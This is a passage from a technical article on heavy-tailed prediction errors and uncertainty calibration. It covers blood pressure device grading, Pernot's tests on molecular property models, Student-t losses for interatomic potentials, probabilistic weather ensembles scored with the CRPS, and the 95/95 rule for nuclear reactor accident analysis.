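|---|---|---|---|
| Needed for grade A | 60% | 85% | 95% |
| Needed for grade B | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Needed for grade C | 40% | 65% | 85% |
| Gaussian errors, mean 0 and SD 8 | 47% | 79% | 94% |
| Mostly small errors, mean 0 and SD 8 | 76% | 95% | 97% |

A device whose errors are Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 8 just meets the 5-and-8 limits but earns only grade C, because fewer than half of its readings are within 5 mmHg. (The ISO standard has a second criterion, which applies to each person's average error. If the mean is zero, the limit for the standard deviation is 6.95, the value at which a Gaussian puts 85% of errors within 10 mmHg.)

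The standard was written for devices with a cuff, so for a pulse sensor it is only a point of comparison. On new patients, the networks fall far short of it for systolic pressure. With a mean absolute error of 12.3 mmHg and a mean error of no more than 5 mmHg, the standard deviation must be at least 11.3 mmHg, whatever the shape of the distribution.

The last row of the table describes a device whose errors have the same mean and standard deviation but a differently shaped distribution. For 95% of readings the errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 4 mmHg, and for the other 5% the standard deviation is 31 mmHg. This device earns grade A, but about one reading in 60 is wrong by more than 30 mmHg, compared with one in 5,700 for the grade C device. Neither the 5-and-8 limits nor the British grades have a separate count of errors that large.

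## Molecular energies and errors with heavy tails

Heavy-tailed errors, like those of the grade A blood pressure device, are common in models that predict the properties of molecules and materials. Most of these models learn from density functional theory (DFT), an approximate quantum-mechanical method, and replace it where it would be too slow. In a series of studies, the chemist Pascal Pernot has shown that heavy tails can make the usual check on a predicted variance unreliable, even when the variance is correct.

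### Three degrees of freedom

Student's t distribution is a convenient model of heavy tails. Its number of degrees of freedom, ν, sets how slowly the tails fall, and its variance is ν/(ν − 2). With ν = 3, dividing by √3 gives a distribution with variance 1:

| | Gaussian | Student's t, ν = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1 standard deviation | 68.3% | 81.8% |
| Within 1.96 | 95.0% | 95.7% |
| Beyond 3.29 | 0.10% | 1.07% |
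| Beyond 5 | 0.00006% | 0.32% |

Here, errors beyond 3.29 standard deviations are about ten times as frequent as a Gaussian implies, and errors beyond 5 standard deviations occur once in 309 cases instead of once in 1.7 million. A check of the 95% intervals on 1,000 test cases would miss this, because the difference between 95.0% and 95.7% coverage is no larger than the usual sampling error.

The tails also make the variance hard to estimate. The estimate is an average of squared errors, so how much it fluctuates depends on the fourth moment, the mean of the errors' fourth powers, which is infinite for ν = 3. The typical error of the estimate then shrinks with the cube root of the number of cases instead of the square root, so halving it takes eight times as much data instead of four. With 5,000 Gaussian errors of variance 1, the estimate is typically within 0.02 of the true value. With 5,000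 errors from the t distribution with the same variance, the largest error alone adds at least 0.24 to the estimate in one sample out of 20.

With ν = 2 the variance is infinite. The variance computed from any sample is still finite, but it tends to grow with the sample size.

### Gaussian cases, heavy-tailed totals

Errors can have heavy tails overall even when a Gaussian is correct for every single prediction (see the section on surface roughness). Suppose a model's errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 kcal/mol for 80% of molecules and 4 kcal/mol for the other 20%. The overall variance is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 16 = 4, so the overall standard deviation is 2 kcal/mol. About 2% of errors are larger than 3.29 overall standard deviations (6.58 kcal/mol), compared with 0.1% for a single Gaussian, and nearly all of them come from the 20% of molecules with the larger standard deviation.

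This happens whenever the variance differs between cases. For errors e that are Gaussian given σ,

$$\frac{\mathrm{E}(e^4)}{\big(\mathrm{E}(e^2)\big)^2} = 3\,\frac{\mathrm{E}(\sigma^4)}{\big(\mathrm{E}(\sigma^2)\big)^2}$$

which equals 3, the Gaussian value, only if σ² is constant. In the example it is 9.75. If the variances follow an inverse gamma distribution, a common model for variances, the errors follow Student's t exactly.

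Dividing each error by its predicted standard deviation gives a z-score, which helps to tell the two situations apart. If the model correctly predicts a standard deviation of 1 for the easy molecules and 4 for the difficult ones, the z-scores are Gaussian and the heavy tails disappear. If heavy tails remain, either the individual errors have heavy tails or some of the predicted standard deviations are wrong. A model that predicted 2 for every molecule would have the right variance on average, but its z-scores would have the same heavy tails as the errors.

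A small ensemble can create heavy tails too, because a standard deviation calculated from a few members is uncertain. Pernot (2023), in *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics*, notes that with n members and Gaussian errors the mean squared z-score should be (n − 1)/(n − 3) instead of 1, which is 2 for five members.

In real datasets, z-scores usually keep some of the heavy tail of the errors. In *Validation of ML-UQ calibration statistics using simulated reference values*, Pernot (2024) fitted t distributions to the z-scores of nine published datasets covering diffusion, perovskite crystals, the energies of small molecules, and logP, which describes how a substance divides between octanol and water. The fitted degrees of freedom ranged from 1.4 to 20.1, and Pernot rejected a Gaussian shape for seven or eight of the nine datasets. Differences in variance explain part of the errors'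 heavy tails. For one diffusion model, fits in a companion paper gave about 2 degrees of freedom for the raw errors and about 8 for the z-scores.

### Two tests that should agree

If predicted variances are right on average, the mean squared error should equal the mean predicted variance, and the mean squared z-score should equal 1:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e_i^2 \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \sigma_i^2, \qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left(\frac{e_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2 \approx 1$$

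Unlike the z-score test, the comparison of averages does not depend on which error belongs to which uncertainty. In the 2023 primer, Pernot generated 5,000 errors from known standard deviations and then shuffled the standard deviations among the cases. The ratio of the variance of the errors to the mean predicted variance was still 0.98, but the variance of the z-scores rose to 53.8.

Both tests check only average calibration. The primer adds two stricter requirements. Consistency means the uncertainties are right at every level of predicted uncertainty, so predictions with a stated standard deviation of 2 have errors with a standard deviation of 2. Adaptivity means they are right across the range of inputs, for example for both light and heavy molecules. A model can be consistent without being adaptive if, among molecules with the same stated uncertainty, it overstates the uncertainty of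 light ones and understates that of heavy ones.

Heavy tails cause problems even for the average. In *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions*, Pernot (2024) applied both tests to the same nine datasets of 2,040 to 13,885 cases each. A dataset passed if a 95% bootstrap interval for the statistic included the target value. The tests gave opposite results for five of the nine datasets. They gave the same result for only 14 of a further 33 datasets of material properties, which Jacobs and colleagues published in 2024.

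For the energies of 13,885 small molecules, the root-mean-square error was 26% larger than the root mean predicted variance, with a confidence interval from 0.1% to 68%. The mean squared z-score was 0.97, with an interval from 0.94 to 1.01. A few very large predicted uncertainties dominate the first comparison but have little effect on the mean squared z-score, because a z-score divides each error by its predicted uncertainty.

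Real data can't show which result is right, so Pernot also simulated datasets of 5,000 cases with correct uncertainties. A sound test should accept 95% of these datasets. With Gaussian errors and widely varying variances, the z-score test did so, but the comparison of averages accepted fewer than 80%. When the errors followed a t distribution, both tests became unreliable below about 6 degrees of freedom, and at 2.1 they accepted only 65%. The bootstrap intervals were too narrow because resampling a dataset can't produce extreme errors that aren't in it.

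A bad dataset can also pass the test. One of the 33 datasets has 5,905 elastic properties, with five enormous errors. Its mean squared z-score is about 820 instead of 1, but it passes because the bootstrap interval is so wide. Rescaling the predicted variances to bring the score down to 1 would make every prediction interval 29 times as wide because of five cases.

### Counting misses instead of squaring errors

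An interval check counts an error of 1,000 standard deviations as one miss, the same as an error of 2 standard deviations. *On the good reliability of an interval-based metric to validate prediction uncertainty* (Pernot, 2024) replaced the variance tests with this check. The uncertainties were still standard deviations, so the check needed a multiplier to convert them into intervals. For t distributions with more than 3 degrees of freedom, an interval of ±1.96 standard deviations has coverage within about half a percentage point of 95%, so the Gaussian multiplier is adequate.

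Pernot judged 16 of the 33 datasets too heavy-tailed for the z-score test, but only 10 too heavy-tailed for the coverage test. Eighteen of the other 23 passed the coverage test, and the five that failed had slightly too much coverage, at most 97%.

This success is specific to the 95% level. At one standard deviation, the coverage was too high in all 33 datasets, as expected from the 81.8% in the table. The ten excluded datasets failed because of the multiplier. One can count misses for any distribution, so heavy tails alone would not have prevented a check if those models had reported quantiles directly.

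Tails also affect the expected normalised calibration error (ENCE) from the blood pressure comparison. Pernot found that the ENCE of a perfectly calibrated model is above zero and depends on the assumed shape of the errors, and concluded that the ENCE can't validate a model when that shape is unknown. Wibbeke and colleagues found it to be one of the two most dependable of their 13 measures. These findings are compatible, because Wibbeke and colleagues tested whether measures rank results sensibly, and a measure can do that without having a fixed value that counts as a pass.

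The median absolute z-score is a robust statistic, meaning that extreme values hardly affect it. But it describes the middle of the distribution, so getting a 95% interval from it again requires assuming a shape. The median should be 0.67 for a Gaussian, but it is 0.44 for a t distribution with ν = 3 and variance 1. A developer who expected 0.67 and concluded that the uncertainties were too large would shrink them by a third, and the "95%" intervals would then cover 89%. *How to validate machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2022) argues against relying on robust statistics alone for models of forces between atoms.

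### Training with a Student's t loss

Developers can also build heavy tails into the model. Instead of a Gaussian, the network outputs a t distribution with centre μ, scale s and degrees of freedom ν. Apart from terms that depend only on ν, the loss is

$$L = \log s + \frac{\nu+1}{2}\log\left(1+\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{\nu s^2}\right)$$

Under the Gaussian loss, the gradient with respect to the predicted mean grows in proportion to the size of the error, e. Under the Student-t loss with ν degrees of freedom and scale s, the size of the gradient is (ν + 1)e/(νs² + e²), which peaks at e = s√ν and then declines, so a very distant value has little influence on the predicted mean.

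For the ten roughness values that included one outlier of 2.5 µm, a t distribution with ν = 3 gives μ = 0.94 and s = 0.18. Its 10% and 90% quantiles are 0.64 and 1.24, compared with 0.47 and 1.73 for the Gaussian. Replacing 2.5 with 25 would barely change the t quantiles. However, the t distribution assumes that the tails are symmetric and follow a power law, so it is also wrong if the large errors all lie on one side.

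Several recent force models use such a loss. A machine-learned interatomic potential predicts the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the force on each one, so that a simulation can move the atoms step by step. *Equivariant Evidential Deep Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) predicts a three-dimensional t distribution for each force. It reports better calibration than ensembles on water, molecules and silica glass, with less than a quarter of the computation per prediction. A constraint on the tail parameter keeps the degrees of freedom above 3, so the variance always exists but the fourth moment may not. A test based on squared errors could therefore be as unreliable for this model as for Pernot's datasets.

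Su, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EPIC*, set the lower limit for their distribution of the total energy at 2 degrees of freedom, above which the variance is finite. Of 79,020 test structures, 525 came so close to this limit that the predicted variance practically diverged. Su and colleagues leave these structures out of some results and treat them as the most uncertain group in others. Judging by the average errors with and without them, the 525 had a typical error of about 0.19 eV per atom, seven times the overall average, so the diverging variance correctly warned of large errors, although its value was not a usable estimate of their size.

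After recalibration on separate data, the 95% intervals of Su and colleagues covered about 96% of both energies and force components. For the forces, recalibration multiplied the predicted standard deviations by about 48 and added a small constant. The recalibrated intervals are Gaussian. Because Gaussian and t intervals nearly coincide at 95%, the good coverage is not evidence about the tails, which were the reason for using the t distribution. Other developers use a Gaussian throughout, as in *Bayesian E(3)-Equivariant Interatomic Potential with Iterative Restratification of Many-body Message Passing* (2025).

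### Forces on unfamiliar atoms

Rare errors matter more in a simulation than in a table of predictions because, as *MARA* (2026) points out, a few large force errors can accumulate and drive the atoms into an unphysical arrangement. *FP-DeErr* (2026) found that general-purpose potentials predicted the size of the force to within 0.5 eV/Å for 73% to 98% of atoms, depending on the model. A model with a low average error can therefore still have much larger errors on a substantial share of atoms.

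Some of these can be predicted from how unfamiliar an atom's surroundings are. *A latent-space extrapolation grade built into graph atomic cluster expansion foundation potentials* (2026) grades each atom by its distance from the training data. On a validation set from the OMat24 collection of materials, the results for the two ends of the scale were:

| Grade | Share of atoms | Median error (eV/Å) | 99th percentile (eV/Å) |
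|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 33.5% | 0.136 | 0.87 |
| Above 5 | 0.1% | 0.377 | 154 |

If the force errors were Gaussian with the same spread in every direction and for every atom, the 99th percentile would be 2.2 times the median. The actual ratio is 6 for the most familiar atoms and about 400 for the least familiar. Sorting by grade separates easy cases from hard ones, but a single Gaussian would still fit the errors within each grade badly.

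A quantile of held-out errors works better than a variance when errors have heavy tails. Kermode (2026), in *Jackknife-conformal uncertainty for linear ACE potentials*, tested this approach on two models of silicon. The predicted spread for each atom reflects how much the fit changes when training configurations are left out one at a time. A single conformal quantile then scales the spread for all atoms. The resulting 90% regions covered 87% of test atoms for the smaller model and 90% for the larger one, but the larger model's coverage was 78% in crystals with a missing atom and 100% in liquid silicon.

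Kermode's study also contains an extreme case of an unstable variance. In one refit, the root-mean-square ratio of error to predicted spread was 3.6 billion, while the 90% quantile of the same ratios was 17.2. A few atoms had a predicted variance of almost zero, which made their ratios very large. Because these heavy tails come from the small denominators, neither a better potential nor a t distribution for the errors would remove them.

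Letting the scale depend on the atom's surroundings can make coverage more even. *Flexible Uncertainty Calibration for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2025) reports more reliable coverage with this approach on a large molecular dataset, using only about 50 calibration configurations. Kermode found a similar gain for kinds of silicon represented in the training data. But on cracks and dislocations missing from that data, the learned scale reduced the larger model's coverage from 93% to 87%. Atoms there can have larger errors than the well-predicted atoms they resemble, but the learned scale narrows their regions because of the resemblance.

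All these intervals are meant to cover the DFT result. In *Errors that matter*, Kellner, Hansen and colleagues (2026) note that the approximations in DFT are often the main reason predictions differ from experiment, and they calibrate an ensemble of potentials on experimental data instead.

### Extrapolating the far tail

None of the checks so far can confirm a one-in-100,000 error rate from a few thousand cases. Extreme-value theory offers a model for the tail alone. Above a high threshold u, and under mild conditions, the excess of an error over u approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

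$$P(e-u > x \mid e > u) \approx \left(1+\frac{\gamma x}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\gamma}$$

Here σ sets the scale of the tail and γ sets its shape. A positive γ gives a power-law tail, with γ = 1/ν for Student's t. At γ = 0 the tail is exponential, and a negative γ means that errors have a maximum. The rest of the distribution can have any shape, but the threshold must be high enough for the formula to hold and low enough to leave enough data above it. The errors should also be independent, but errors for atoms from the same simulated structure are not.

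Junike and Oesting (2025), in *Accuracy estimation of neural networks by extreme value theory*, applied the method to a network that prices stock options. All the inputs lie in fixed ranges, so the error of a continuous network has a maximum, and they constrained γ to be negative. Using test sets of 100,000 cases, they estimated a 0.26% chance of an error above a third of a cent, close to the true figure of 0.25%. This agreement comes mostly from counting, since they set the threshold so that 270 errors exceeded it. The estimates also stayed accurate down to a probability of about 0.01%, which is better evidence for the method. Below that they became unreliable, because the maximum error is hard to estimate. At 0.01% a test set still has about ten errors to count, so the method smoothed the observed tail but did not extrapolate far beyond it.

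For molecules, the constraint on γ could lead to a dangerous underestimate of how often large errors occur. Even if the error has a maximum, that maximum may be so large that the tail follows a power law over the whole range that matters. The t distribution with ν = 3 is again an example. If we set γ = 0, the heaviest tail that the constraint approaches, and match the average excess over u = 3.29, the fitted tail predicts errors beyond 20 standard deviations in about one in 1.4 million cases, but they actually occur in one in 19,000.

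## Weather forecasts delivered as samples

The models in the previous sections predict one quantity or a few at a time, but a weather forecast has to cover the whole atmosphere. *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) describes GenCast, a Google DeepMind model that represents the weather at one moment by 84 fields, such as temperature and humidity at various heights, on a grid of 720 by 1,440 points, or 87 million numbers in all. A mean and a variance for each number would not show how the numbers vary together, and a complete table of their covariances would have 3.8 quadrillion entries.

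Forecasters therefore issue samples. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a physics simulation about 50 times, from slightly different starting states and with random perturbations along the way. Each run is one member of the ensemble and describes a complete possible future. If 15 of 50 members have rain in Paris on Friday afternoon, the estimated probability of rain there is 30%. (In the blood pressure study, an ensemble was a group of networks. Here it is a group of forecasts, which can all come from one network.)

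Trained networks now produce such ensembles too. GenCast was the first to beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble at high resolution. ECMWF has run its own trained ensemble, AIFS ENS, every day since July 2025. The strongest system in 2026 is Google's WeatherNext 3.

### Averages of different futures

Suppose tomorrow has a 60% chance of staying dry, and if it rains, the amount follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 5 mm. The overall mean is then 2 mm and the standard deviation 4 mm. A Gaussian with these two numbers gives the wrong answer to almost every question about rain:

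| | Gaussian, 2 ± 4 mm | Actual distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly zero | 0 | 60% |
| Below zero | 31% | 0 |
| Above 10 mm | 2.3% | 5.4% |
| Above 20 mm | 0.0003% | 0.7% |

Samples can represent the spike at zero, since 30 of 50 members can be dry. But a network doesn't automatically produce exact zeros. The first version of AIFS ENS produced traces of rain in deserts, typically less than 0.1 mm in six hours, which can add up to 12 mm in a month. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that the new version reduces this problem by not allowing negative rainfall, much as NPL's guide replaces negative concentrations with zero.

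A mean forecast can also mislead when a storm's track is uncertain. Suppose a storm in the northern hemisphere is equally likely to pass north or south of a town. Air circulates anticlockwise around the storm, so the town gets a 20 m/s wind from the west if the storm passes to the north, and from the east if it passes to the south. The two wind vectors average to zero, so a forecast of the mean would show calm weather in the town even though a gale is certain.

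Networks trained to minimise squared error predict the mean, which blurs their maps and makes their wind speeds too low. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) found both problems in one such network, GraphCast, in the preprint of *GenCast*, and its wind speeds were much too low. The GenCast model had almost no bias in wind speed, because users can calculate the speed in each ensemble member before averaging.

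### Places and hours that vary together

Separate quantiles for each place would solve the rain problem but not the storm problem. Suppose the storm will hit exactly one of two towns, A or B, each with a probability of 50%. A regional rescue service wants to know the probability that it will have to help both at once. The forecasts for the individual towns are consistent with any probability from 0 to 50%, and assuming independence gives 25%. In a good ensemble, no member has the storm hitting both towns, so the estimated probability is zero.

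The same issue arises with totals. Suppose ten wind farms each have a Gaussian forecast with a mean of 50 MW and a standard deviation of 10 MW. The 5% quantile for one farm is 33.6 MW, but the 5% quantile of the total is ten times that, 336 MW, only if all the farms rise and fall together. If they are independent, the total's 5% quantile is 448 MW, and the grid operator needs a reserve of 52 MW instead of 164 MW to cover a shortfall from the mean. With an ensemble, the operator adds up the ten farms within each member and takes the quantile of the totals. A dam operator who needs the total rain over three days can likewise add up the hours within each member, which accounts for the dependence between them.

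Price and colleagues tested this with 5,344 real wind farm sites, using an idealised formula to convert wind speed to power. For regional totals, GenCast's continuous ranked probability score (CRPS, lower is better) was about 20% below the physics-based ensemble's up to two days ahead and 10–20% below it from two to four days. The test used wind at a height of 10 metres, while most turbines stand closer to 100 metres, so it is better evidence of how well GenCast captures the dependence between places than of how well it predicts actual power output.

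To keep these links, a user has to keep each member's values together. If someone corrects the forecast for each wind farm separately and then sorts the corrected values from lowest to highest, the seventh value at one farm no longer belongs to the same future as the seventh at another. In 2013, Roman Schefzik, Thordis Thorarinsdottir and Tilmann Gneiting described a simple way to restore the links. At each farm, the highest corrected value goes to the member that originally had the highest value, the second highest to the member that originally ranked second, and so on.

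### From noise to weather

GenCast is a diffusion model, the kind of model behind many image generators. Its developers trained a network on 40 years of ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. They added random noise of varying strength to the change from one weather state to the next, and trained the network to recover the original change from the noisy one and the two preceding states. To make a forecast, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in 20 steps, which take 39 runs of the network. This produces a prediction of the weather 12 hours later, which becomes input for predicting the following 12 hours.

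The forecasts are sharp even though the training minimises squared error. At the start, when the candidate is nearly all noise, the network predicts an average, with a faint storm on both tracks. But the random noise slightly favours one track. After a few steps the candidate resembles a storm on that track, the other track becomes implausible, and the network is averaging over very similar futures. Different starting noise leads to a different member. *ArchesWeatherGen* (Couairon, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses flow matching, a variant of diffusion, to turn the output of an ordinary single-forecast model into samples.

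AIFS ENS and WeatherNext 3 instead give the network random numbers as an extra input and produce the next state in a single run. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS-CRPS*, trained ECMWF's network by running it two or four times from the same starting state with different random numbers. The loss, a version of the CRPS, is higher when the forecasts are far from the weather that followed and lower when they differ more from one another, so the network learns how much the random numbers should change its forecast.

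For a 15-day forecast, one ensemble member takes 1,170 network runs with GenCast and 60 with AIFS ENS. The AIFS ENS method also allows training over several consecutive steps, so the network learns to handle its own errors. Lang and Magnusson (2025) report in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that the method was also more accurate than diffusion in ECMWF's tests.

Training WeatherNext with the CRPS has a weakness in principle, because the loss averages scores for single places and variables. A network that sent the storm to towns A and B independently would get the same score at each town as one that always sent it to exactly one of them. Scoring the number of towns hit would reveal the difference, with a CRPS of 0.125 for the independent version and 0 for the correct one. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025), which introduced the method behind WeatherNext,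 notes that GenCast's training, by contrast, explicitly targets the joint distribution of the next state.

Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) find in *WeatherNext 3* that the dependence is largely realistic in practice. A likely reason is that the network's only random input is a short list of numbers that affects the whole globe at once, which makes coordinated changes easier to learn than independent ones. The current version of AIFS ENS uses a loss computed at several spatial scales, which should also help because a region's average depends on how its parts vary together.

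### The CRPS of a finite ensemble

The blood pressure section defined the CRPS for a distribution function. For an ensemble with members x₁ to x_M and an observed value y, it becomes

$$\mathrm{CRPS} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j}|x_j-y| \;-\; \frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_{j}\sum_{k}|x_j-x_k|$$

The first term is the average distance from the members to the truth, and the second is half the average distance between members. Suppose four members predict 0, 0, 2 and 6 mm of rain, and 3 mm falls. The distances to the truth are 3, 3, 1 and 3, which average 2.5. The distances between the six pairs of members add up to 20, and the double sum counts each pair twice, so the second term is 40/(2 × 4²) = 1.25. The CRPS is 2.5 − 1.25 = 1.25 mm.

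This formula treats the four members as the complete forecast distribution, when they are only a sample from it. The double sum includes each member's distance from itself, which is always zero, so the second term is too small on average. The fair CRPS leaves out those zeros by dividing by 2M(M − 1) instead of 2M². In the example, the second term becomes 40/24, or 1.67, and the score falls to 0.83 mm.

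The correction hardly matters with 50 members, because the ordinary CRPS of a perfect ensemble of that size is on average only 2% higher than that of an infinitely large one. With two members it is 50% higher, and the effect on training is worse. If the weather is Gaussian and a network trains on two members at a time, the spread that minimises the ordinary CRPS is just 38% of the correct one. With the fair CRPS, the correct spread minimises the loss.

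However, Lang and colleagues point out a flaw in the fair version. If one of two members is exactly right, the score is zero no matter what the other predicts, so a forecast of 3 mm and 1,000 mm would get a perfect score when 3 mm falls. Exact matches are more likely in training, where computers round numbers coarsely to save time. The first AIFS ENS therefore used an "almost fair" score, which was 95% fair CRPS and 5% ordinary CRPS. By the same Gaussian calculation, the spread that scores best is then 95% of the correct spread for two members and 98% for four.

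### The systems compared

| System | Members | Network runs per member, 15 days | Compared with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenCast (2024) | 50 | 1,170 | Better CRPS on 97.2% of 1,320 targets |
| AIFS ENS, version 1 (2025) | 51 | 60 | Up to 25% better higher in the atmosphere, worse for wind near the ground |
| WeatherNext 3 (2026) | 64 | 60 | CRPS up to 40% lower for temperature at weather stations |
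| Astra (2026) | 50 | 60 | Better on 98% of 570 targets |

A target is one combination of variable, height and time ahead. Price and colleagues caution that their 1,320 targets are not independent, because weather variables are related. The percentage also shows how often a model did better, not by how much. GenCast's largest gains were 10–30%, mostly for the first three to five days.

ECMWF put AIFS ENS into operation alongside its physics-based ensemble on 1 July 2025 (ECMWF, 2025) and replaced it with version 2 on 12 May 2026. Google released WeatherNext 3, which makes a new forecast every hour using recent satellite images, on 3 September 2026. Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026) cites live evaluations by the company Brightband that rank it as the most accurate global model so far. Rasp and colleagues compared WeatherNext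 3 with version 2 of AIFS ENS from 1 July to 11 August 2026. For variables higher in the atmosphere, WeatherNext 3 was about 10% better on average in the first week. Six weeks of one summer are a small sample, but the advantage was consistent across those variables.

The measured improvement in rain forecasts depends on which observations are treated as the truth. At short range, Rasp and colleagues found that WeatherNext 3 had a lower CRPS than earlier global ensembles by up to 60% against a satellite-based rainfall product, up to 30% against ground radar, and up to 10% against rain gauges. The network was trained partly to predict the satellite product, so the radar and gauge figures are more independent evidence. Similarly, most scores in this field measure agreement with an analysis, an estimate of the weather that ECMWF makes by combining observations with its physics model, so an ensemble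 can score well and still share the analysis's errors.

The computing power needed to produce samples is no longer much of an obstacle. In *Efficient probabilistic weather forecasting at quarter-degree resolution*, Choi and Hong (2026) report that Astra, their model from Seoul National University, produces 50 sample forecasts, each covering 15 days, in a total of 34 minutes on one consumer graphics card, with accuracy comparable to GenCast's.

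### Rank, spread and reliability

If an ensemble is perfect, the real weather is like one more member. By the slot argument from the section on measuring instruments, it is equally likely to fall into any of the M + 1 slots between and beyond the sorted members. Forecasters record the slot for many forecasts and plot the counts as a rank histogram. A perfect ensemble would produce a flat histogram. If the members are too close together, the real weather often falls in the outer slots and the histogram is U-shaped. If the members are too spread out, the histogram has a hump in the middle. On dry days, when the observed rainfall ties with many members at zero, the forecaster picks one of the tied ranks at random.

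A useless forecast, such as fifty days drawn at random from past Julys, can produce a flat histogram, just as it can have correct coverage, but it would have a poor CRPS.

The second check compares the ensemble's standard deviation, or spread, with the root-mean-square error of its mean. For a perfect ensemble of M members, the error is √(1 + 1/M) times the spread, the same factor as in the iron ore's prediction interval, so with 50 members it should be 1% larger. Price and colleagues found that GenCast's spread was very slightly too small and its rank histograms were mostly flat. They also built a version that learned to predict the mean and got its variety only from random changes to the starting state. Its spread was much too small, and GenCast beat it on 99% of targets.

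Version 1 of AIFS ENS had the opposite fault, too much spread, for many variables higher in the atmosphere. Lang and Magnusson suspect the cause is the starting states, which it shares with the physics-based ensemble. ECMWF had widened the differences between those states to suit the physics model's larger errors.

Like the Gaussian network for surface roughness, a weather network can learn too little spread if it fits its training data too closely. Rasp and colleagues counter this in WeatherNext 3 with two separately trained networks and a form of dropout. In each training step, all ensemble members share one pattern of switched-off units, so the network can't use dropout to produce its spread. In a real forecast, each member gets its own pattern, which adds some spread. The ensemble is still too narrow for the strength and size of tropical cyclones, more so than its predecessor.

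The third check is closest to what users need. A forecaster takes all the occasions when about 30% of members exceeded some limit, counts how often the weather exceeded it, and repeats this for other percentages. For more than 1 mm of rain in six hours, with the satellite product again taken as the truth, WeatherNext 3's percentages matched the observed frequencies more closely than those of its predecessor and the physics-based ensemble, which were both overconfident. The three checks mostly concern one place at a time, so they can miss errors in the dependence between places unless the forecaster applies them to totals or maxima over a region. GenCast had a better CRPS than the physics-based ensemble on about 98% of 5,400 such regional targets.

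### What 50 members can't resolve

Fifty ensemble members, sorted by value, leave 51 slots where the true value can fall, and two of those lie outside the members' range. In a perfect ensemble each slot is equally likely, so the truth falls outside the range 2/51 of the time, or about 4%. One miss in 25 forecasts is therefore no sign of a faulty ensemble. If the members' spread were 20% too small and everything were Gaussian, the share would be about 9%. For a perfect ensemble with 64 members, the number WeatherNext 3 uses, it would be about 3%.

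Rare events are harder to represent with samples. In an example from Price and colleagues, a cyclone would cause losses 100 times the cost of preparing for it, so preparing is worthwhile whenever the cyclone's probability exceeds 1%. But each member of a 50-member ensemble represents a probability of 2%. If the true probability is 1%, there is a 60% chance that no member contains the cyclone and the forecast shows no risk. For an event with a probability of 0.1%, that chance is 95%.

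Estimating a probability of 1% with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points takes about 10,000 members. At Astra's speed, generating them would take almost five days on one graphics card, or a little over an hour on 100. The alternative is to fit a tail model to the available members, as in the previous section. As with any Monte Carlo calculation, though, more members can't correct a wrong distribution, such as one from a network that makes cyclones too weak.

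### Weather the network has never seen

In tests, GenCast predicted temperatures and winds above the 99.99th percentile for their location better than the physics-based ensemble did at almost all lead times. Values this extreme occur about once in seven years. The training data cover 40 years, so they contain about six examples for each location and many more from similar locations.

Two studies from 2025 examined how well models that give a single forecast predict events beyond their training data. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues removed all strong tropical cyclones, categories 3 to 5, from the training data of the neural network FourCastNet. The network then could not forecast category 5 storms accurately, although its general accuracy was unchanged. When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin, the network could still forecast them there with some skill, apparently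 because it had learned from storms in other basins. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues found that ECMWF's physics model forecast record-breaking heat, cold and wind more accurately than several AI models, which underestimated how often records would be broken and by how much.

The ensembles may do better than these results suggest. A network that predicts a mean smooths out extremes even when its training data contains similar ones, and a network that generates samples doesn't. But sampling doesn't expose a network to storms stronger than those in its training data, so the FourCastNet result is still a reason for caution.

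The evidence for the ensembles themselves comes mainly from individual cases. In April 2025, Storm Hans brought up to 446 mm of rain in 24 hours to the southern Alps. Lang and Magnusson report that AIFS ENS and the physics-based ensemble both gave early signs of an extreme event but predicted too little rain, and that AIFS ENS fell further short. One likely cause of the larger error is AIFS ENS's coarser grid, which is about 30 km instead of 9 km. Two weeks later, AIFS ENS predicted the temperatures of a heatwave in France more closely than the physics-based ensemble did. Rasp and colleagues tested WeatherNext 3 only on rain up to 4 mm in six hours and left extreme rain for later work.

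A model's inputs can also be unfamiliar, even in ordinary weather. When ECMWF updated the physics model that supplies the starting states, the first version of AIFS made errors up to 20% larger in forecasting temperature near the ground. Training on data from the updated system removed the problem almost everywhere, but Clare and colleagues still found slightly worse temperature forecasts in the Arctic, where there were few winter examples to learn from.

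## The 95/95 rule in nuclear reactor safety

Engineers who simulate reactor accidents have to show that the reactor stays below a legal limit, often with about 50 simulation runs. In a loss-of-coolant accident, a pipe breaks and the reactor loses cooling water. The cladding, the thin metal tubes that hold the fuel, then heats up until emergency cooling takes effect. Engineers usually show, with 95% confidence, that the 95th percentile of the highest cladding temperature is below the legal limit. They call this the 95/95 criterion.

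### The law, the guide and the second 95

The US limit on cladding temperature is 2,200 °F, or 1,204 °C. The regulation in force in July 2026, eCFR's *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, also limits oxidation to 17% of the cladding's thickness and hydrogen to 1% of the amount that would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted. An operator who uses a realistic model must account for its uncertainty and show "a high level of probability" of meeting the limits. The regulation gives no number for this probability and does not mention confidence.

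The first 95% comes from guidance by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The original 1974 rule prescribed a deliberately pessimistic calculation. Research then showed that cladding would stay much cooler than calculated and the pessimism was restricting how some plants could operate. In 1983 NRC staff decided to accept statistical analyses as grounds for relaxing part of this pessimism, and in September 1988 the agency amended the rule to allow fully realistic models. NRC's *Best-Estimate Calculations of Emergency Core Cooling System Performance* (1989) accepts a 95% probability level, mainly for consistency with engineering practice in similar matters.

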